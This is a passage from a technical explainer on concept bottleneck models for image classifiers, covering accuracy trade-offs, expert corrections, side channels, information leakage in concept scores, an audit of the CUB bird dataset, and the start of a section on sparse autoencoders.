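On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Sequential training matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the data. But radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the list of concepts leaves out very little. The function $f$ was a small neural network in this test, so a reader can inspect the ten scores but can't read off weights as in the raven example.

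On the birds, where $f$ was linear, joint training had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two methods were more than 6 points higher. These gaps probably understate the accuracy lost by predicting only from concepts. The network in the last row of the table learned from the same concept labels but didn't have to predict the species through them. Learning the concepts made it more accurate than the ordinary network, and its error rate was 3.7 points lower than joint training's.

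A bottleneck can help when the training photographs contain a misleading clue. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network mislabelled 62.7% of the test photographs, while the bottleneck models mislabelled 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

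### How well corrections work

To simulate an expert who corrects the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept scores with the recorded labels. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten scores reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, independent training gave the lowest error, probably because its $f$ had learned from recorded labels. The other two methods had fitted $f$ to predicted scores, which are distributed differently.

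Corrections can also slightly increase the error. This happened on the X-rays when Koh and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 in joint training, which also made the predicted scores match the true concepts less closely. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which joint training starts out more accurate but gains less from corrections. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when $f$ was linear than when it was a small neural network, but they could not explain why.

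Correcting several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours together, substantially improved accuracy on the birds. This result is optimistic. The original concept labels were noisy, so the researchers had given every bird the majority labels of its species. A "corrected" wing colour was therefore the typical colour for the species, and enough corrections nearly identify the species. The corrections also came from a simulated expert that never made a mistake.

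In most concept-based classifiers, correcting the score for one concept, such as "large", doesn't change the score for another, such as "thick beak", even if large birds are more likely to have thick beaks. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a small module to a trained model to estimate how its concepts vary together, so that correcting one score can also update related ones.

### Fitting concepts onto a trained network

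Labelling images with 112 concepts takes a lot of work, and most image collections have no such labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze a trained network and remove its last layer. For each concept, they find a direction in the activations, as TCAV does, using 50 pairs of images that may come from a different dataset. An image's concept score is how far its activations lie along that direction. A new linear layer then learns to predict the true labels from these scores, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

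The directions can also come from words. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, and it converts both into lists of numbers that are similar when the caption fits the image. If the frozen network is CLIP's image half, the numbers for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept direction, without any example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that this works less well for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of skin cancer.

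When the concepts aren't sufficient, the *hybrid* version adds a second linear layer that works directly on the frozen network's activations $a$:

$$\text{label score} = f(\hat{c}) + r(a)$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit $f$ first and then hold it fixed while $r$ learns to make up for what it misses. These are some of their results with concepts from labelled images:

| Task | Original | Concepts only | Hybrid |
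|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels, accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels, accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the concepts-only version as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100, but the gaps on CIFAR-10 and the second set of skin lesions are larger than "comparable" suggests. *On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, a replication study, generally supported the claim that the method preserves performance but could not sufficiently replicate some of the original paper's other results.

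As Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps the original network's frozen layers and replaces its classifier with a new one. Despite the name, it is not a post-hoc explanation of the original classifier, because the new classifier may label a photograph differently and its weights don't explain why the original chose its label. The hybrid version is designed to preserve the original's accuracy, but it too is trained on the true labels rather than the original's outputs. Koh and colleagues' models replace the whole network.

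### Letting other models propose and score the concepts

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the choice of concepts too:

1. They ask GPT-3, an early large language model, for the most important features of each label, things often seen around it and broader categories it belongs to.
2. They delete concepts that are too long, too similar to a label or to each other, or apparently absent from the training images.
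3. CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept.
4. A linear layer on top of a frozen network learns to produce scores that rise and fall with CLIP's. Concepts that it can't reproduce well enough are dropped.
5. A final linear layer predicts the label, using about 25 to 35 concepts for each.

Like the post-hoc models, this keeps the frozen layers and replaces the classifier. The frozen network no longer has to be CLIP, however. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the result with the standard network and with a sparse version of it, which uses equally few weights per label but puts them on unnamed activations:

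| Dataset | Standard | Sparse, unnamed activations | Label-free concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

On ImageNet, limiting the number of weights lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and switching to named concepts lowered it by another 2.4. On three of the other datasets, the concepts gave higher accuracy than the same number of raw activations. One concept score combines many activations, so 30 scores can carry more useful information than 30 activations.

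On birds, the label-free and post-hoc methods each lost 2.4 points relative to the original network. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.3% with the label-free model and from 61.2% to 58.8% with the post-hoc one. Both groups say they started from the same publicly available bird network, yet they measured different accuracies for it, so the label-free model's higher score does not show that its method is better.

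There is a more basic reason for caution about these small losses. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that when the step from activations to concepts and the step from concepts to labels are both linear, together they amount to a single linear layer. The zebra score from the previous section, $3a_1 + 4a_2$, shows the effect. Take any two concepts with different directions, say $c_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1 - a_2$. Then

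$$3.5\,c_1 - 0.5\,c_2 = 3a_1 + 4a_2$$

The concept layer reproduces the original score exactly, whatever the two concepts are named. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for a frozen network with 2,048 activations, so its concept layer can hold all the information in those activations. The limit on the number of weights restricts this somewhat, but high accuracy in such a model is still weak evidence that the named concepts are sufficient. Tapli and colleagues therefore put a non-linear step between the activations and the concept scores.

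### Why an incomplete list limits accuracy

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a task with a deliberately incomplete list of concepts. They took eight yes/no attributes of celebrity photographs and made each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations a separate class. The model received concept labels for only six of the attributes.

Even if a model predicts all six attributes correctly, four labels remain possible, one for each combination of the missing two. If these labels are equally common and the scores contain nothing beyond the six attributes, the best possible accuracy is 25%. This is the lost variation from the surrogate calculation, with the true label in place of a model's output, and a better $f$ can't reduce it.

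A complete list of concepts can still fail if $f$ is too simple. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) uses a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts are the identities of the digits, which determine the answer. But a linear layer can't correctly identify every pair that sums to 7. It would have to give high scores to (0, 7) and (7, 0) and low scores to (0, 0) and (7, 7), yet the two high scores must have the same total as the two low ones because they add up the same four weights.

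### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues let more information through by replacing each concept's single number with a list of numbers, an *embedding*. For each concept, the network computes two embeddings from the image, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent", along with a probability $p$ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

$$p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

If $c^+$ is (2, 1), $c^-$ is (0, 3) and $p$ is 0.1, the label layer receives (0.2, 2.8). If an expert sees that the concept is present and sets $p$ to 1, the label layer receives (2, 1) instead. To make such corrections more effective, the researchers replaced a random quarter of the probabilities with the true values during training.

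Both embeddings depend on the image, so two photographs with the same probability for "white wings" can still produce different inputs to the label layer. These differences carry the extra information. On the celebrity task, the model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a comparable network trained without concepts. The images in this test were few and small, so it is uncertain whether the advantage would hold at a larger scale.

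The embeddings carry considerable information beyond the concept probabilities. After training an embedding model on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, the researchers could predict the other 84 from its embeddings with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the embeddings are meaningful. It also means that a reader who sees only the 28 probabilities misses much of what the label layer uses.

### Side channels and how much a model depends on them

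A *side channel*, such as the second layer in the hybrid post-hoc model, carries information from the image to the label without passing it through the named concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes such a connection as reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck. Side channels can also make corrections less effective. If an expert changes "bone spur" from 1 to 0, the side channel may still carry evidence of the bone spur, as Koh and colleagues warned. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections had little effect on models with extra unnamed numbers in the bottleneck, although these models were accurate without corrections.

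Debot and Marra show that many designs, including concept embeddings, fit one scheme in which the label depends on the concepts $c$ and a side channel $z$. To measure how much a model relies on $z$, they run it again with $z$ replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as the average of $z$ over the training data. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 test images keep their label, the score is 60%. The paper gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points for this example, but its formula gives about 4.3.

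A readable label layer doesn't guarantee a high score. Debot and Marra imagine a linear layer that puts all its weight on one side-channel number, which already encodes the label. Anyone can read the weights, but they show only that the prediction came from the side channel.

Models trained purely for accuracy had low scores. This was true even of flexible models on the digit task, where the concepts contain everything needed. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty during training for differences between the predictions with and without the real side channel. This gives developers a dial between accuracy and independence, and the price of turning it depends on the task:

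- Flexible models on the digit task reached high accuracy with almost no reliance on the side channel.
- Models with a linear label layer had to choose on the same task. They were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.
- On celebrity photographs, the most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In predicting "young", the penalty shifted the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "grey hair".

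The last result suggests that some models use a side channel simply because nothing in their training discourages it. But the model trained with the penalty still has its side channel, so 84.75% is not the accuracy of the concepts alone.

### How much accuracy the concepts cost

Tapli and colleagues give some of the most useful recent comparisons because they test both classifiers on the same frozen network's activations. One is a plain linear layer, and the other is a concept model with a non-linear concept step and label-free concepts. The concept model's label layer also learns to imitate the plain layer's outputs. This raised accuracy on 100 of ImageNet's labels from 82.3% to 85.5% when SAIL, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, scored the concepts.

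| Images | Frozen network | Concepts scored by | Plain layer | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 labels | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, 100 labels | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 labels | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.3% | 35.4% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from half a percentage point to 12 points. Between the first two rows, only the model that scored the concepts changed, and most of the loss disappeared. Part of the loss that seems to come from using understandable variables therefore comes from measuring them badly. Accuracy barely fell with the strongest network, but its task was also the easiest in the table. Scenes remain hard to classify, perhaps because a list of visible objects and properties describes a place less completely than it describes an animal.

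Tapli and colleagues also report 86.7% on birds, 92.5% on CIFAR-100 and 54.6% on Places365, all well above the label-free results of 2023. But they chose the best combination of models for each dataset, and on CIFAR-100 and Places365 the frozen network was much stronger, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better concept methods.

The evidence that understandable variables need not reduce accuracy is stronger for tabular data, because the variables usually have names already and nobody has to estimate them from pixels. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The comparison focused on generalised additive models, which learn a curve for each variable instead of a single weight, then add up the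 results.

Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Additive models with flexible curves and methods that search for a formula consistently did best when the target was a number, but no method was reliably best when it was a category. If a linear model does badly on named variables, replacing it with one that uses curves may therefore help, without switching to less understandable variables. The study compared these methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how their accuracy compares with a neural network's.

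In Rossberg and colleagues' medical data, choosing understandable variables reduced accuracy very little, but using only five of the 24 variables reduced it by several points. The image results fit the same pattern. Ten findings were enough for knee X-rays because radiologists grade knees by those findings, but 170 general concepts left an 18-point accuracy gap on CIFAR-100. Rudin's weaker claim about vision, that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy, therefore holds for some tasks, but it depends on a list of concepts that covers the task and a reliable way to score them.

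## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

A concept model can be accurate because its scores contain information that has nothing to do with their names. Suppose a model has to tell two species of bird apart and its only concept is "yellow belly". Every bird of both species has a yellow belly, so the concept should be useless. But the network gives the first species a score of 0.81 and the second a score of 0.89. The label layer can then learn the rule

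$$\text{second species} - \text{first species} = 100 \times (\text{yellow belly} - 0.85)$$

The result is −4 for the first species and +4 for the second, which gives the right species a probability of about 98% in both cases. The explanation correctly lists a yellow belly, but it also lists it as the reason for the choice of species, which makes no sense.

This is *leakage*, where a concept score contains information beyond the concept it is named after and the model uses that information to predict. Leakage can also make corrections harmful. If a birdwatcher confirms that a bird of the first species has a yellow belly and sets the score to 1, the difference becomes +15 and the model confidently picks the wrong species.

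Joint training rewards this behaviour. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Scoring both species at 0.85 gives a concept loss of 0.1625 per image, while scoring them at 0.81 and 0.89 raises the average only to 0.1636. The label loss, meanwhile, falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.018. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same trade-off with cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, but the network can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, so the label layer can tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

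### Leakage without joint training

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also occurs with sequential training, which does nothing to encourage it. They used images of handwritten digits without any 4s or 5s. The two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were false for every image, so the label network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

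This happened because the scores still varied from image to image. A score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance reflects what the image looks like. The "is 4" scores largely followed the main direction along which the digit images differ, with a correlation of −0.72. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

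Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The signs of those two numbers alone give an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the label depends on the third number whenever they differ. A jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the missing number, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed score for the missing concept didn't prevent this leakage.

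### What binary scores fix

An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1. Both birds then get a 1 for "yellow belly", and the label layer can't separate them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests this on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. Models with unrounded scores were still highly accurate, and rounding lowered their accuracy to about 50%, as it should.

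Rounding often lowers accuracy on real tasks too, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. The concepts may leave out information the task requires, and a network that predicts each concept separately can't represent that some exclude each other, such as fur and scales. Unrounded scores compensate for both problems by leaking information. To supply what the concepts leave out, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed binary variables, which users can average out to get a prediction from the named concepts alone. To capture how concepts depend on each other, their network predicts them one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones.

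Rounding concept scores to binary values can reduce accuracy only slightly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports a drop from 67.5% to 67.3% on bird photographs and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. Park's own model, which learns typical combinations of concepts, reached 72.4% on the bird photographs with binary concepts.

But binary scores can also leak, because a wrong score can be informative. If both species have short tails but the network gives the first a 0 for "long tail" and the second a 1, the label layer can separate them as easily as before. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns of leakage through binary concepts that are irrelevant to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless binary concepts, each recording only which side of a random boundary an image falls on. Even a modest number captured more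 information about the digits than one might expect. Ten such boundaries can sort images into up to 1,024 groups, and images in the same group tend to be similar.

### Why meaningless variables can predict well

Unrounded scores preserve even more information. In the earlier zebra example, two arbitrary mixtures of two activations were enough to reproduce the original score. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a network with thousands of activations may need far fewer mixtures, because the activations of real images don't vary independently.

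Suppose a layer has three activations, and the third always equals the sum of the first two. Two concepts with arbitrary weights, which someone has named "striped" and "wooden", are

$$c_1 = a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3, \qquad c_2 = 2a_1 + a_2 - a_3$$

A photograph with activations (2, 1, 3) gets scores of 7 and 2. Replacing $a_3$ by $a_1 + a_2$ turns the two equations into $c_1 = 3a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1$, so

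$$a_1 = c_2, \qquad a_2 = c_1 - 3c_2, \qquad a_3 = c_1 - 2c_2$$

This returns 2, 1 and 3. A label layer can combine these steps with the original classifier's weights and make exactly the same predictions, although neither concept means anything.

In the general case, an image has $d$ activations $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a shorter list of $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix. The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ contains $K$ random directions and $\sigma$ is a reversible function. Undoing $\sigma$ gives

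$$\sigma^{-1}(c) = PUz$$

This is a system of $K$ equations with $m$ unknowns. If $K$ is at least $m$, random directions almost certainly determine $z$ uniquely, and

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c)$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the system. The label layer then applies the original classifier's weights to $a$.

The derivation assumes that the activations lie exactly in a flat subspace, which is at best approximately true. If they lie on a curved surface of $m$ dimensions, the number of random directions needed to preserve its geometry grows linearly with $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. Recovering the activations may then require a more flexible label layer.

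Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random directions on bird images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and artificial images, training only a linear label layer. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the original network, and they could reconstruct the activations more precisely. Models with real lists of concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. The accuracy of a post-hoc or label-free concept model is therefore very weak evidence that its concepts mean anything.

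### Two ways to learn the wrong concept

The shape, colour and texture of every object in the artificial pictures are known, so the concept scores can be checked directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained models to sort single objects into 36 classes, where guessing would be right about 3% of the time. They then compared each trained label layer with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, applying the correct rule to them should give the right classes.

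| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained label layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
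| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label layers were almost perfect throughout, so accuracy on the task concealed every failure.

One cause of failure is that many post-hoc models learn "striped" from one collection of images and apply it to another, where stripes look different. Developers can estimate this risk without concept labels by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated difference between the collections is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On the artificial pictures, the correlation between this estimate and the change in concept error from one collection to the other was more than 0.9.

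The other cause is systematic errors in automatically generated labels. Random errors largely cancel out, which is why mislabelling a quarter of the concepts did so little damage. But if a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the concept layer learns to detect water. For a linear concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the exact condition under which wrong labels do no harm:

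$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c} - c^*)\,a_j\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every activation } a_j$$

Here $\tilde{c}$ is the generated label and $c^*$ the true one. The errors must not rise and fall with any activation.

They suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation between errors and activations. Grounding DINO, an object detector, has the lowest correlation (0.142) and so ranks ahead of CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). Yet it did by far the worst under the correct rule. It often failed to detect concepts that were present, and because most concepts are absent from any one picture, a detector that rarely reports a concept can still have high concept accuracy. The correlation is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't rank labelling models reliably.

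Leakage and wrongly learned concepts are separate problems. The model in the first row of the table had correct concepts, but its trained label layer still used extra information in the scores. The correct rule can't use that information, but it fails when the concepts themselves are wrong.

### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Much of the evidence for concept models comes from Koh and colleagues' version of the bird dataset CUB. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined both this dataset and the models trained on it.

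In the original dataset, each photograph's concept labels came from a single online worker. These labels match the species-wide ones in Koh and colleagues' version for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were sure of raises this to 84%, so careless guesses aren't the main reason for the disagreement. Sometimes a typical feature is out of view, and sometimes a bird differs from most of its species, as when males and females have different plumage.

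A network that always agreed with the workers would therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time. The models in the audit match them 95% of the time, which they can only do by predicting features that are typical of the species but that the workers didn't see in the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts alone identify a species by training several classifiers on the workers' labels, without the photographs. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, far below the 70% or more that concept models commonly reach. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because the labels contain mistakes and a photograph can show how yellow a belly is, not just whether it is yellow.

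To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a new linear classifier, called a *probe*, on each model's concept scores:

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embeddings | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
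| Concept embeddings | Photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The embedding model relies on information that its displayed scores don't contain. That information is in the embeddings, since a probe on them recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy. The joint bottleneck model has a much smaller gap, but this doesn't make its scores meaningful. With species labels, rounding the scores hardly matters, because each species has its own combination of 112 ones and zeros. A network can recognise the species from any cue and output the matching combination, even when its scores are binary.

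The next experiment limited what each score could depend on. Saralajew and colleagues replaced a network that uses the whole photograph with BagNets, which compute their variables from small squares. They trained these models only to predict concepts and used a probe to measure how well the scores identified the species:

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
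|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the information about species therefore seems to come from outside the local patch. Leakage doesn't explain all of the fall, because small squares also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise, and changing the network may alter more than the size of the area. When the researchers also trained the 33-pixel model to predict species, the probe's accuracy rose to 55.0%, but concept accuracy fell to 70.6% because the label objective pushed the scores away from the concepts.

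The 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support, but the scores don't necessarily contain the same information. Because each score comes from one square, the researchers could check whether that square lay near the right body part, within about 34 pixels:

| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
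| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

When labels were assigned by species, the model often predicted the labels for the belly, wings and tail from the head. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determines all the other labels. Restricting the model to small squares of the image doesn't prevent this, because the head fits into a square. Labeling each photograph individually reduces the problem, though tails remain difficult.

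Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to. The 33-pixel model's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, compared with about 0.08 when the blur was in a random place. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135. The embedding model's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random blur. Yet its predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores alone would not show why.

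The audit covers one dataset and doesn't test corrections directly. But if a "yellow belly" score depends on the head, a birdwatcher who corrects the score by looking at the belly is correcting something other than what the model measured.

### Comparing the tests

A simple test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images. The labels then contain no information about the images, so any accuracy above chance is due to leakage. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The test shows whether a design can leak, but not how much it leaks with real concepts.

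Another test replaces a model's concept scores with the true concepts. This should improve the model's predictions, so if accuracy falls, the model's own scores probably contained information that the true concepts don't. Park uses both tests and reports heavy leakage in label-free models but none in Park's own binary model.

Substitution has two weaknesses as a test for leakage. A label layer trained only on scores like 0.81 and 0.89 may perform poorly when given an exact 1, even without leakage. With CUB's species labels, the test can also miss leakage entirely, because the complete set of "true" concepts identifies the species and raises accuracy whatever the original scores contained.

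Other tests use *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the leakage of label information into a concept score as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c};y) - I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the score, $c$ the true concept, $y$ the label and $H(y)$ the uncertainty about the label in bits. If the two yellow-bellied species are equally common, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true concept reveals nothing about the species and the score reveals everything, so leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows the binary concepts, which is also 1 bit here.

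Measuring one concept at a time can miss leakage in a combination of scores. In the example of cats and dogs, lighting might shift the fur and tail scores together by much more than the gap between them. Neither score alone would then reveal much about the animal, but the difference between them would identify it.

Developers can also use such measures to reduce leakage, by adding them to the training objective as a penalty. Moreau and colleagues do this for a model that classifies news articles from text and images, and report much less leakage with accuracy similar to an ordinary network's. In an earlier version without the penalty, poorly detected concepts leaked more information about the label, and the concepts that leaked more about the label also tended to leak information about one another.

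### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. In practice, lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model must either use information beyond the listed concepts or be less accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out and is separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. The yellow-belly score fails the second condition because one number holds both the concept and the clue to the species, so correcting the concept erases the clue. If the model passed on the clue in a separate, unnamed number, it would keep the clue after the correction.

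To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong labels when all concepts have their true values. In one test, the model had only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, plus 500 unnamed activations. Its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 concepts. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model, which had the unnamed activations, also responded well to corrections.

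Its label layer also appeared to use the concepts in a similar way. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the leaky model shared only 2.01.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can do harm. Some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete. Leakage may also help models exploit misleading shortcuts, and it may make corrections less reliable when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the last two concerns as legitimate and doesn't try to refute them, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

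The evidence on weights is also limited, because the largest weights may not account for most of a prediction. For example, five concept weights of 2 add up to 10, while 500 unnamed weights of 0.1 add up to 50. The corrections on CUB again used species labels, which give some information about the answer, although Espinosa Zarlenga found the same trends on other tasks.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies to the general objection by arguing that, when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The missing concepts are needed to explain the correct labels, but a model without leakage doesn't use them to make its predictions. If it confuses two species, that is because their listed concepts look the same, and a reader can see this in its scores. With the leaky model, a reader can't tell how much of a prediction came from the 500 unnamed numbers.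 That may be acceptable to a doctor who mainly wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections, but not to an auditor who needs to know what the model relied on. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, but argue that developers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

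## Learned features in place of a network's raw activations

A list of named concepts always leaves part of a network's activations undescribed. Researchers can instead look for readable variables in the activations themselves and name them afterwards. They usually don't read the activations one at a time, because a single activation can be as hard to interpret as a single pixel. A *neuron* is the unit that computes one activation, and it is *polysemantic* if it responds to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

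The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network may have to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. TCAV finds one such direction from labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder is trained to find thousands or millions at once without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

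Suppose a layer has only two activations. A cat's face produces (4, 3), the front of a car (4, −3) and a tree (−5, 0). The first activation is 4 for both the cat and the car, so it can't tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder could describe this layer with three features, one more than the number of activations. Its *encoder* computes them as

$$\text{cat} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{a_1}{8} + \tfrac{a_2}{6}\right), \quad \text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{a_1}{8} - \tfrac{a_2}{6}\right), \quad \text{tree} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(-\tfrac{a_1}{5}\right)$$

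where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The cat's face gets 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other two. The *decoder* then multiplies each feature by its direction and adds up the results, which gives 1 × (4, 3) and so rebuilds the original activations.

Two activations can represent three features only if the features rarely occur together. A picture with a cat's face and a tree might produce the sum of their activations, (−1, 3). The encoder then gives 0.375 for "cat" and 0.2 for "tree" instead of 1 for each, and the decoder returns (0.5, 1.125).

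Real autoencoders learn their weights from a large collection of activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a standard form, in which $x$ is the list of activations, $f$ the list of features and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

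The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many active features. It multiplies each feature's activation by the length of the feature's direction, $W_{\text{dec},i}$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate.

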